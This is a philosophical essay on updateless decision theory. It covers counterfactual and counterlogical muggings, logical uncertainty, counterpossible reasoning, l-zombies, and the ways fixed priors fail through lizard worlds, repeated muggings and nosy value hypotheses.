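In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, so the middle agent refuses to pay. The agent pays when the heads branches have more than 1/101 of the weight, by the same arithmetic as for an agent that suspects it is a simulation. The heads branches have far more weight than this with a fair quantum coin, and far less with Nesov's coin.

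Greaves's proposal doesn't put Alice in the middle row. Before the measurement, both the heads person and the tails person are her successors, and a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her. After tails, the heads person is more like a sibling than a successor, so a measure of care for her *future* branches gives that person no weight. Alice would have to extend her concern to branches outside her future, as the agent that dislikes inequality did. If she also shared that agent's dislike of inequality, she might still refuse, this time because paying creates a gap of $10,100 between the branches.

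The mugging also causes trouble for diachronic consistency. If the tails successor cares only about their own future, they would prefer to refuse, and the heads successor has nothing to decide. The axiom would then seem to require Alice to prefer the policy of refusing, even though paying is better according to the Born weights. Wallace can answer that the axiom is meant for cases in which each successor's choice affects only that successor's branch. Ordinary quantum bets are like this, which is why Wallace could say that an Everettian using the Born rule would bet exactly like someone who believes in one world and treats the weights as chances. With Omega involved, however, the Everettian in the middle row pays after tails, while someone who has the same concern for everyone who exists but believes in only one world refuses.

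Alice can defend treating the coins differently if her concern is for people who exist. Suppose the $10,000 would go to famine relief. Her refusal over the quantum coin leaves real people in the heads branch hungry, while her refusal over Nesov's coin leaves almost no real people hungry. Price's remark about the legless man supports her: we ignore merely possible victims because they don't exist, and that reason doesn't apply to real ones.

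But Alice can't defend the difference by saying that paying was the better policy before the toss. As long as she doesn't know how Nesov's coin will land, paying is worth the same $4,950 for either coin. She would want to bind herself to pay in both cases, and would then regret the contract only for Nesov's coin. An agent that refuses to pay in either case has this kind of conflict with both coins, while one that keeps its prior weights never has it. So the difference is reasonable as a statement of what Alice values, but it doesn't give her a stable policy, and the Born rule doesn't require it.

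A modal realist also couldn't excuse a refusal by saying that nobody would have benefited, because on their view a heads world exists whichever coin Omega uses. They could give Lewis's reason, that the people who would have benefited belong to another world, but this is just as good a reason for an Everettian to refuse when Omega uses a quantum coin.

In practice, Alice would seldom know which kind of coin she was facing. Wallace thinks most branching probably comes from chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow large, and the tumbling of an ordinary coin might magnify quantum effects enough to give heads and tails similar weights. If she cares equally about people in both branches, she should pay whenever she thinks the chance of similar weights is above 1%, after allowing for her doubts about the Everett interpretation. Nesov's stipulation rules out this reason for paying, so anyone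 who still pays has to give weight to a world in which almost nobody lives.

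## Weighting logically impossible worlds

Nesov's coin could have landed heads, so an agent that gives weight to the heads world is weighting a possible world. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, one of the two worlds contains a contradiction. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit can't tell which one, but still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

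In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks what the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is. Nobody has proved that pi's digits are evenly distributed, but Yuan suggests that most people would still give each of the ten possible values a probability of about 1/10. This is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about something that already follows from what one knows. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's entire code without knowing what the program outputs.

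The usual rules of probability don't allow an agent to give any weight to logically impossible worlds. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. The axioms of arithmetic imply that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, so an agent that is certain of the axioms should be certain of the digit. If it gives a probability of 1/2 to the digit being odd, it breaks the rules.

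A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replies that a probability of 1/2 is consistent with what the agent has worked out so far, just as early physicists didn't misuse probability by believing Newton. The comparison is imperfect because the physicists needed new observations to correct their view, while the agent only needs to think longer.

### A digit instead of a coin

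Nesov proposed the counterlogical mugging as a sequel to his original coin-flip case. Omega asks the agent for $100 because the 10,000th digit of pi is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would pay when the digit is even. Before the agent calculates the digit, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, the same as in the coin-flip case.

The coin and digit cases differ once the agent has calculated the digit and got 8. After a coin lands tails, the heads world can still be described without contradiction, but a world where this digit is odd cannot. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the *principle of explosion*), so one can prove both that Omega pays $10,000 in that world and that it pays nothing. The agent then has no definite payoff to multiply by its weight of 1/2.

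Omega has a similar problem. Suppose it uses the next digit, which is 5, and so must decide whether to pay out. It needs to know what the agent would do after finding the digit even, but if it runs the agent's program unchanged, the program will calculate that the digit is odd. Nesov therefore has Omega alter the program, replacing any calculation of whether the digit is even with the answer "yes", and then check whether the program hands over the money.

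The best policy depends on which of these Omega does.

| Policy | Worth if Omega runs the agent unaltered | Worth if Omega inserts "even" |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the digit comes out odd | $5,000 | $0 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If Omega leaves the program alone, an agent with the middle policy looks like a payer whenever the digit is odd and keeps its $100 whenever the digit is even, so it can gain by acting on its own calculation. The mugging is therefore a dilemma only if Omega changes the answer.

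One critic objected that there is no objective fact about what a program would do if a false arithmetic statement were true, so the prediction just reflects how Omega chose to alter the program. The critic also asked whether Nesov would pay if Omega used the parity of zero. Nesov answered that the alteration would be much harder to make, because basic facts about parity affect far more of an agent's thinking than one remote digit does. He thought the same idea still applied.

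Some versions of the problem don't need an impossible world. If Omega picks at random between the 10,000th digit and the 10,001st, the alternative is a world where it picked the other one, and the random choice works like a coin toss. Omega could also tell the agent that the digit is even. The agent's program has a definite response to that message, whether or not it is true.

Even when Omega does alter the program, an agent might pay without giving any weight to an impossible world. If its calculation gives "even", it can't be sure whether the digit really is even or Omega has inserted that answer to make a prediction. As before, the agent may suspect that it is in a simulation, and a probability of about 1% is enough to justify paying.

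### Paying for an impossible world

Someone who treats both kinds of uncertainty alike will pay Omega whether the bet depends on a digit of pi or a coin. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supports this with an example in which an AI that can't calculate the digit has to write a successor that can, and the successor will meet Omega. Only whether the successor pays matters, so the AI is in effect deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI is willing to bet on digits of pi at all, it should accept, which means writing a successor that pays even when the digit is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

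An agent that always does what its earlier self would have wanted must keep its weights over mathematical statements forever. It might have to accept bargains that help copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. The post calls this startling but says it is hard to avoid. One commenter thinks this reasoning confuses descriptions with the things they describe. The commenter argues that an agent can care about worlds, or even about abstract mathematical structures, but a false statement about a digit doesn't describe anything for it to care about.

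That is a good objection to reading the weights as care. But the AI doesn't need that reading, because it gives the odd digit a weight of 1/2 simply because it doesn't know the digit. The successor does know, so it needs some other reason to pay. The AI can have good reason to build a successor that pays even if the successor has no good reason to pay, just as the person has excellent reason to become a payer before the toss.

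In *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, Wei Dai describes an agent that wants only paperclips and controls a universe that could produce either $10^{10}$ paperclips or $10^{20}$ staples. Omega tells the agent that it was given control because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either $10^{20}$ paperclips or $10^{10}$ staples. The staple agent now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. With a weight of 1/2 on each parity, swapping is worth ½ × $10^{20}$ paperclips and not swapping is worth only ½ × $10^{10}$. But the paperclip agent has checked the digit, and if it hands over control now, it gets no paperclips.

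A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* would keep control, because once both agents know the digit, the world it rules out doesn't matter, although it would if a coin had decided the outcome. The reply was that if Omega had explained everything to an agent still too slow to calculate the digit, the agent should have changed itself into one that gives up control. This is the same disagreement as before, and the larger sum at stake doesn't settle it.

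An agent can give weight to an impossible world and still do arithmetic. Suppose someone offers $10 for correctly naming the parity of the digit. The best policy by the prior is to calculate the digit and name its parity, just as one would look at a coin before calling it. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, an account of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore looks for a theory under which an agent calculates the digit for an ordinary bet but still pays in the mugging.

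### Updating only on calculations

An agent could instead keep its prior weights whatever it observes, but drop any world it rules out by calculation. It would then pay in the coin case but refuse in the digit case.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives a reason for treating the coin and the digit differently. An updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of worlds, and from its observations it learns only which of them it is in. Seeing tails doesn't change what the heads world is like, so paying is still worth $4,950 across the collection. When the agent calculates the digit, it learns that one of the worlds should never have been in the collection. Once that world is removed, paying loses $100 in every remaining world.

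Another defender made a more practical case in a discussion with Martín Soto, who has written about how updateless agents interact. The defender argued that the rule never discourages clear thinking and still lets an agent cooperate with good predictors in realistic cases. Counterlogical muggings are probably rare, and an agent that expects one can commit in advance to paying. The defender accepts losing some money in these muggings because refusing to update on logic seems to create even worse problems.

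The claim about clear thinking isn't quite right. In Nesov's case, an agent that follows this rule and never checks the digit will pay, and its policy is worth $4,950. If it is going to check, it will refuse after an even digit, and its policy is worth nothing. So before calculating the digit, the agent would pay up to $4,950 to avoid the calculation.

The first of Soto's two objections to the rule is that calculation and observation aren't sharply separate. He cites the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that there is a clear boundary between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on experience. Someone who reads a digit of pi off a pocket calculator learns some arithmetic by observing a screen. Conversely, if the combination of a safe is the answer to a mathematical problem, solving the problem is a step towards learning whatever ordinary fact is written inside.

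The defender would count anything that comes in through the agent's senses as an observation and anything the agent works out internally as a calculation. This rule is clear enough to apply, but it means that an agent pays if it has only heard the digit from Omega, which never lies, and refuses if it has worked out the digit itself, which is strange because it is certain of the digit in both cases. Soto is willing to assume that advanced AI systems would all draw the line between observation and calculation in the same place, so he doesn't rest his case on this objection.

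He worries more that other agents won't follow the rule, because an agent that responds to whatever it calculates may be easy to exploit. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which this happens. A human and an agent that can perfectly simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human expects the agent to predict any number and respond to it, so the human writes 9. The agent's best response is to write 1, so it gets only $1 because it can predict the human's choice.

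Soto would be happy to update on calculations if he were sure that everyone else would too. He doubts it, because agents may start with different weights and commit themselves before they have thought much. His opponent asked for a realistic example in which ignoring calculations is useful, and saw no problem in a few agents behaving that way. Soto replied that making commitments isn't an easy fix, since an agent would have to choose them early, when it knows little and may choose badly. He sees this as part of a general trade-off between learning and coordination. The number game shows that the danger is real, but not that an agent should keep giving weight to a false digit of pi. A policy of ignoring the human's number, say by always writing 5, can be best even if the agent gives the false digit no weight.

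### What the agent knew when it set its weights

Whether an updateless agent pays Omega in a bet on a digit of pi also depends on what the agent knew when it set its weights. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because the first digit is odd, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been even. Abram Demski, who otherwise defends paying Omega, thinks it sensible to refuse this offer. Almost anyone able to understand it already knows that pi starts with 3, so the world where the first digit is even has no weight in the prior, and the expected value of paying is −$100.

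Many digits are neither obvious nor completely unknown. Paying is worthwhile whenever the prior gives more than 1/101 of the weight to the parity that would have earned the $10,000, by the same arithmetic as for an agent that suspects it is a simulation. Someone who half remembers the digit and is 95% sure of it should still pay, while someone who is 99.5% sure should refuse. Demski says that for the fifth digit, we can't call either answer simply right or wrong.

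This also explains why the AI in the successor example should agree to pay over the millionth digit but not over whether 1 equals 1. It could never have been uncertain that 1 equals 1, so it would never have wanted a successor that pays in that case. Demski adds that an agent learns how to reason by reasoning, so it has no original standpoint from which to weight every mathematical statement correctly. He expects an agent to refuse a few muggings at first, but thinks something has gone wrong if it keeps refusing.

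As a result, two agents that know the same mathematics can act differently because one of them fixed its weights earlier. As with the coin, this difference is easier to accept if the weights express how much the agents care about each world than if they express beliefs.

### If arithmetic were different

All of these views need some account of what an impossible world would be like, if only so that Omega can make its prediction. A *counterpossible* is a conditional about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that ordinary decisions require counterpossibles too.

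One example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the other program's choice as fixed. If that program cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so a program that follows the theory defects. But identical programs can't choose differently, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. To compare these results, the program has to consider both outputs, though it will produce only one. The other output is logically impossible, just as it is impossible for the 10,000th digit of pi to be odd.

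People seem to handle some counterpossibles easily. The unsolved P versus NP question asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. If the answer were yes, much of the encryption on the internet would be breakable. This conditional seems true, and would still seem true if someone proved that the answer is no. But if the answer is no, then by the principle of explosion a yes would also imply that the encryption is perfectly safe.

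Soares and Fallenstein's first attempt extends the causal graph, in which one finds the effect of an act by cutting the links into it, setting it to a chosen value, and following the links out of it. The new graph adds a node for the output of the shared program, with a link to each player's act. Setting that node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and get 2 each, and setting it to "defect" gives them 1 each.

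It is unclear how to build the graph in general, because this requires recognising the same program when it is written in another language or deliberately disguised. Partial copies are even harder to handle. Suppose the opponent matches the agent's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but these values follow only if the graph correctly separates what depends on the agent's program from what is random.

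We also don't know how far a change should spread. If we set the 10,000th digit of pi to 7, we have to decide whether a program that calculates pi by a completely different formula also gets 7. If it doesn't, the two formulas disagree. If it does, we must also change the arithmetic that the second formula uses, and nothing in the graph determines where to stop.

The second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. Let A() be the agent's program and E() a program for its whole environment. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each one it goes through the acts. It returns the first act *a* for which standard arithmetic proves

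$$A()=a\;\rightarrow\;E()=o$$

where *o* is the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act leads to 3, then finds one that cooperating leads to 2, and so it cooperates. No computer could always tell whether a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical method.

The trouble comes from proofs that an agent won't take some action. Suppose an agent can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its program always outputs Low. Arithmetic proves that it doesn't choose Medium. "If it chooses Medium, it gets 3" then counts as true, because anything follows from a false assumption. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it returns Medium as the best choice.

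The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates its own choices. If it found a proof that it wouldn't take some act, it could also prove that the act led to the best outcome. It would then take either that act, which contradicts the proof, or another act already proved to lead to the best outcome. So it gets the best result it can prove is available. This doesn't help with the digit of pi, since the digit isn't the procedure's own output. Arithmetic proves that the digit is 8, so assuming that it is odd implies both that Omega pays and that it doesn't.

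*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports three attempts to weight inconsistent theories. One adds axioms at random and rejects only those that quickly lead to a contradiction, but it can reach a point where it would reject both a statement and its denial. Another scores theories by how many randomly chosen consistency checks they pass, and treats whatever holds in the best-scoring theory as what would be true. Standard arithmetic is consistent with either the claim that it is consistent or the claim that it isn't, so under this method both claims follow from arithmetic.

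The most promising attempt draws valid proofs at random, with weights that depend on their length. Among the drawn proofs that start from "the agent pays" and end in some amount of money, the share that end in $10,000 is the probability of getting $10,000. The proofs can come from an inconsistent theory, such as arithmetic plus a false claim about the billionth digit of pi, because deriving the contradiction would take a very long proof, while a short one can describe how Omega responds to agents that pay. With suitable weights over the theories, an agent using this method pays in the mugging and still calculates the digit for an ordinary bet.

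Choosing "suitable weights" is much of the difficulty. Proof lengths also change when an agent adds to its axioms theorems it has already proved, so agents with different mathematical training could disagree about what would have happened. Omega would need to use the agent's standard of length. Otherwise, the agent could pay and still get nothing in the odd world.

In 2015 Soares and Fallenstein doubted whether a satisfactory general theory of counterpossibles exists, and hoped that a better theory of logical uncertainty would help. *Logical induction*, published the following year, describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them with further calculation. This helps with how confident to be about a digit, but doesn't by itself explain what would follow if the digit were different. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* later called the problem of counterfactuals,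 including logical ones, "mostly settled", provided some of the mathematics works out. This was more a forecast than a solution, because the formal results had not yet been written up.

### People whom nobody runs

Fallenstein calls a person who could have existed but never does an *l-zombie*, short for "logical philosophical zombie". An l-zombie is a program that would produce all of someone's thoughts if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does. L-zombies aren't logically impossible, but they matter here because Omega can base its actions on what one of them would choose.

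An l-zombie is a person described by a program that is never run. If someone did run it, the l-zombie would say, "I am conscious, so I can't be an l-zombie." Fallenstein asks how a real person can trust the same reasoning. Unless the universe is enormous, nearly all the human lives that a program could describe never happen, so someone who refused to update on their own experience would have to conclude that they are almost certainly an l-zombie. Pointing to the simple laws of physics doesn't help, because some of the programs that are never run describe people who remember finding simple laws.

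Fallenstein tries to resolve the problem by considering what happens if everyone reasons "I think, therefore I am". A great many l-zombies then reach a false conclusion, but anyone who actually experiences this thought is correct. Fallenstein also suspects that there are no human l-zombies, because the universe may be so large that every possible human brain exists somewhere.

A commenter thought there was no problem, because an l-zombie never says or thinks anything, just as a calculator that nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9, although we know what it would display. Anyone who is actually wondering whether they are an l-zombie can therefore be sure they aren't. This seems right about what a person can know, but it doesn't settle what they should do, since Omega may have acted on the program's output even if nobody ran the program.

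Fallenstein therefore lets people use "I think, therefore I am" to form beliefs about the world, but not to make decisions. In the case where a rare coin result decides the fate of humanity, someone who sees that result should still choose "destroy". They should be sad rather than cheerful, because if anyone really experiences making that choice, humanity is about to die.

In another version, Omega tossed the coin a million years ago, and the common result would have made Omega turn the star Alpha Centauri purple. Everyone alive has always known that the star isn't purple, so they would never have wanted to commit to choosing "destroy". Fallenstein once thought that this made "save" the right answer, but later favoured "destroy" here too, because the program that describes someone under an ordinary Alpha Centauri has the same output whichever way the coin landed.

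Accepting this doesn't commit anyone to paying Omega over a digit of pi. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega wants to know how the agent would respond to being told that it is even. If the agent would take Omega's word, the person who hears the message is at worst an l-zombie, and their program gives a definite answer. But no program that calculates correctly can find this digit even, so Omega can't consult an l-zombie who has checked the digit and found it even. Omega has to invent such a person by tampering with someone else's program.

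## Choosing when to fix the weights, and how fixed weights fail

An agent that means to keep its prior weights has to choose which prior to use. In the mugging, the obvious choice seems to be the weights it had just before the toss. But suppose the agent first took Omega's coin to be fair and then, before the toss, read a record of 1,000 earlier tosses in which only five came up heads. By the weights it had before reading the record, paying is worth $4,950. By the weights it had afterwards, with heads at 0.5%, paying is worth 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50. The record and the sight of the coin are both evidence, but an agent that fixes its weights before reading the record accepts a bad bet, while one that fixes them after seeing a fair coin land tails turns down a good one.

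### Learning without updating

Martín Soto, who objected to updating on calculations alone, sees a trade-off between learning and coordination. An agent usually does better if its actions depend on what it has learned. But in the mugging, an agent whose action depends on how the coin landed stops cooperating with the version of itself that saw heads.

An agent that knew exactly which situations it would face could have both. Soto imagines a quiz host who will ask about a remote digit of pi. The agent could calculate the digit, answer the host, and forget the digit before Omega arrives. But agents rarely know that much about their future, and often can't even list the facts they might learn.

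Soto thinks that an agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use still faces the same problem when it makes that decision. If it decides based on all the facts, then after tails it will decide to use the fact that the coin landed tails. If it decides without looking at them, it is following its prior again.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied to Soto that updateless agents have no reason to avoid information. When they learn something, they respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, so information can't hurt them unless somebody deliberately punishes them for knowing it.

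The record of tosses illustrates this. Suppose the agent's prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and that the record reliably shows which coin Omega has. Suppose also that Omega predicts what the agent would do if it had the same record and the coin landed tails. Paying after a lopsided record then lowers the value of a policy by 0.5 × 49.50 = $24.75, while paying after an even record raises it by 0.5 × 4,950 = $2,475. The best policy is therefore to pay only if the record is even, which lets the agent use the record without updating on it.

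Soto accepted all this. His point was that before acting on a piece of evidence, the agent has to use its prior to decide how far its acts should depend on that evidence. No rule for when such dependence is safe works for every prior.

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a version of the game of Chicken. Alice and an opponent drive towards each other, and each can swerve or "dare" by driving straight on. The opponent moves first, but can predict how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if the opponent swerves and she dares, −1 if the opponent dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice would dare regardless, and dares if it predicts that she would swerve in response. A "crazy" opponent always dares.

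Let *p* be the weight Alice's prior gives to the crazy opponent. Daring whatever she sees is worth −10*p*, while swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. She should therefore always dare if *p* is below 1/10, and swerve when the opponent dares if *p* is higher. If two updateless Alices see the opponent dare, one with *p* at 5% will dare and one with *p* at 20% will swerve, though neither has reasoned badly.

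If two such agents meet in a game of chicken, and each gives a high weight to the other's yielding, they crash. Thinking longer might have prevented this, but each has a reason not to wait, because the first driver to throw their steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver notices. Soto worries that advanced AI systems might commit themselves early for this reason, based on priors they have barely examined. Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent can use any evidence that is worth using according to its prior, but this doesn't protect the agent if the prior is bad.

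### The same coin every week

Fixed weights can also cause trouble when nobody is competing. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Abram Demski, 2024; UDT is updateless decision theory) describes a case where Omega comes back a week after the agent has paid. Omega asks for another $100 based on the *same* coin toss, and explains that it will do so every week. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted the agent would pay.

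Someone who pays every week for 50 years, or 2,600 weeks, hands over $260,000 if the coin landed tails and would have received $26 million if it had landed heads. Under the prior, this policy is worth 2,600 × $4,950 = $12.87 million, so the updateless agent pays every time. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. Readers who wouldn't feel foolish can imagine that Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

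Two replies seem right but incomplete. Wei Dai sees nothing wrong with paying, since the calculation that justified the first payment gives the same result every week. A commenter adds that this is a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski had already granted that, for an updateless agent, choosing between "always pay" and "always refuse" is the same problem as choosing whether to pay once. If it was reasonable to pay the first $100 for the sake of the heads world, it is reasonable to pay the hundredth, which brings the same benefit there, as long as the agent can afford it.

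Repetition therefore adds no new argument against paying. Demski later conceded that the case persuades only people who already share the intuition behind it, and one commenter became more willing to pay over the coin, though not over the digit. But the case separates two reasons for paying that are easy to confuse. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, a payer would almost certainly end the 50 years about $12.87 million richer in the actual world. With a single coin that has landed tails, the payer only loses money. So someone who favours paying because payers tend to get rich has a reason to pay when each coin is new, but not when the same coin is used every week.

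### Lizard worlds

Demski begins the stronger case by asking how an agent came to have the right prior for the mugging. Authors usually give the agent a prior that matches the story, with half the weight on heads and half on tails. A real agent has to find out what sort of world it lives in, so it needs a broad prior that leaves some weight for very strange worlds.

One of these might be a world of powerful lizards who value updateful choice for its own sake. They reward anyone whose policy is to choose updatefully everywhere, including on Earth. Suppose the agent's prior gives this world a weight of one in a million and the reward is R dollars. Refusing Omega on Earth gives up about $4,950 under the prior and gains R/1,000,000, so the updateless agent refuses if

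$$R > 4{,}950\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 4.95\text{ billion}$$

Even if the agent has lived on Earth for decades and is certain that it will never meet a lizard, the lizards' rewards count just as much, because they depend on its whole policy and the lizards' world keeps its prior weight. This is itself a mugging, since the agent gives up money on Earth for the sake of a world it knows it isn't in. Other imaginary beings could reward almost any conduct, so an agent with a broad prior may never come to act sensibly in the world where it lives. People who say that updateless agents pay Omega assume that nothing else in the agents' prior interferes.

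Dai replied that every Bayesian has this problem. An ordinary updateful agent might never eat apples because it gives a high weight to a god who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating them. The natural remedy is reasonable priors, which presumably give such gods very little weight, and this should work against lizards too.

Demski thinks the updateless agent is much worse off. An updateful agent can lower the weight of a strange hypothesis when evidence counts against it, and a designer can correct its estimates with feedback. An updateless agent keeps the prior weight. Updating wouldn't help with Dai's god, because by design nothing anyone observes before death bears on whether he exists. But that also means the person who avoids apples may turn out to be right, whereas the agent that obeys the lizards already knows that it isn't in their world.

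The prior might be less fragile than Demski suggests. Another commenter pointed out that "anti-lizards", who punish what the lizards reward, would cancel out the lizards if both had the same weight. Demski agreed that the original claim was too strong, but doubted that everything would cancel. That doubt is reasonable because the cancellation has to be nearly exact. If the lizards have a weight of one in a million and equally generous anti-lizards have nine-tenths of that, the lizards still determine what the agent does once the reward exceeds about $49.5 billion.

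Giving more weight to simpler worlds doesn't clearly help either. Lizards who reward the same conduct in every world can be described without a special clause about Earth, so their world might have a fairly short description. Limiting how good any outcome can be works better. If nothing can be worth more than $1 billion, a world with a weight of one in a million can contribute at most $1,000, and the agent pays Omega after all. But the limit only reduces the influence of each strange world, and a broad prior contains very many of them.

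### Nosy neighbours

An updateless agent can have similar trouble finding out what to value. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) imagines that people have narrowed their values down to two equally likely possibilities, puppies and rainbows. They build a powerful machine that can determine which is correct within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong one is worth nothing.

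A policy of making whatever the evidence favours is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50. An updateless machine therefore acts on the evidence, as Yudkowsky would expect.

This changes if the two hypotheses are *nosy neighbours*, meaning that each assigns value to what happens in worlds where it is false. Under the rainbow hypothesis, rainbows then have value even in the world where people value puppies, and likewise for puppies under the puppy hypothesis in the world where people value rainbows.

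| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only the world where it is true | Each counts both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Make what the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what the evidence favours | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, always making rainbows scores 100 + 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, for an average of 100. The updateless machine now makes rainbows no matter how clearly the evidence shows that people want puppies.

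With these numbers, always making rainbows is the better policy only if the hypotheses are very nosy. If each hypothesis gives outcomes in the other world a fraction *k* of the weight it gives outcomes in its own, always making rainbows is worth 50 + 50*k*. Following the evidence is still worth 95, so *k* has to be above 0.9. But if puppies were worth 50 instead of 90, following the evidence would be worth 75, and a *k* above 0.5 would be enough. The less is at stake under one hypothesis, the less nosy the other has to be to determine the choice in both worlds.

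It makes no sense for a hypothesis about plain facts to give weight to outcomes in worlds where it is false. One commenter compared the problem to choosing between two envelopes, one holding $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long calculation would show which is which. An updateless agent does the calculation, if it has time, and opens the envelope with the $100. If the money is in the right-hand envelope, nobody thinks the left-hand one still holds $100.

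Values are different, because people often apply them beyond their own circumstances. Someone who thinks torture is wrong usually thinks it would still be wrong if everybody approved of it. Nosiness requires only a counterfactual utility and facts in the actual world about what would happen elsewhere. These facts could come from a detailed simulation, or from mathematics, which contains a description of both worlds somewhere. Demski doesn't want to solve the problem by giving nosy hypotheses no weight, because human values may well be nosy, and a machine that had ruled this out could never discover it.

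A commenter on *Geometric UDT* denied that anything had gone wrong. The commenter argued that if which world is actual doesn't matter under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees, provided that the even odds describe what people want, since someone who likes both equally would be happy with rainbows. But if the odds express doubt about values people already have, rainbows might be a disaster by those values, and the machine could easily have avoided it.

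Demski's further claim, that following the evidence is better by people's true values whichever those are, is false in the nosy case. If people really value puppies, following the evidence gives them 90 instead of nothing, but if they value rainbows in both worlds, it gives them 100 instead of 200. Following the evidence rules out the worst result, but someone who simply maximises the average has no reason to accept a lower average to avoid that result.

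### Revising the prior

If the trouble comes from a bad prior, an agent could improve the prior and keep choosing updatelessly. Macé and colleagues focus on possibilities that an agent has never thought of, rather than ones it considers unlikely. Suppose an agent considered only fair coins when it set its weights. When it reads the record with five heads in 1,000 tosses, a *closed-minded* updateless agent treats this as an extraordinary fluke and keeps paying Omega. An *open-minded* one realises that coins can be biased. It asks what weight it should have given to biased coins at the start, then follows the policy that is best under the corrected prior.

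Unlike an agent that updates, the open-minded agent still gives weight to the heads world after it sees tails, and it still pays if the coin is fair. It changes its weights only when it thinks of a new possibility or, in a further extension, when it finds better principles for setting them. Closed-mindedness can also fail outright, since a player who discovers a new rule halfway through a game may find that their plan includes an illegal move.

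Open-mindedness can leave Alice worse off. Suppose she plays Chicken without having thought of crazy opponents, who dare whatever she does. She plans to dare and expects any opponent to foresee this and swerve, but her opponent dares. She now thinks of crazy opponents and decides that her prior should have given them a weight of 1/2. Under this corrected prior, daring is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. A normal opponent can foresee all of this, so it dares in order to put the idea into her head. Alice then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

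Macé and colleagues define a second version in which the agent keeps its plan whenever revising it would let somebody exploit the agent in this way. In that version Alice dares, although daring is four points worse by the prior she now accepts. They prove that no rule can always be both best by the corrected prior and safe from exploitation, and they prefer the version in which the agent is sometimes exploited. Their preferred version seems the better choice if crazy opponents are real, but less attractive if most of the "new possibilities" an agent hears about come from people who profit when it believes them.

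It is also unclear how much weight a new possibility should get. One proposal, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios among the old possibilities the same. If rain had three times the weight of snow before the agent had heard of hail, it should have three times the weight afterwards. This rule doesn't determine the weight of hail itself, and critics have argued that the ratios shouldn't always stay the same, because discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old ones. An agent that learns hail exists might reasonably decide that it is somewhere colder than it thought, and so give snow more weight relative to rain.

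Adding new possibilities also doesn't help with the repeated mugging, in which the agent knew from the beginning that heads was possible, or with lizards that were already in the prior. Open-mindedness helps in these cases only if the agent finds a principle that gives those worlds less weight, and Demski believes such principles are worth looking for. A defender of fixed weights will say that an updateless agent sacrifices something on Earth only when it has a good reason to. Demski answers that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is.

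Demski imagines designers who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is right, though the machine they are building will be able to. If acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic, they will want the machine to drop it instead of averaging over both forever. He thinks we are in the same position, because none of us knows precisely what our prior is or ought to be.

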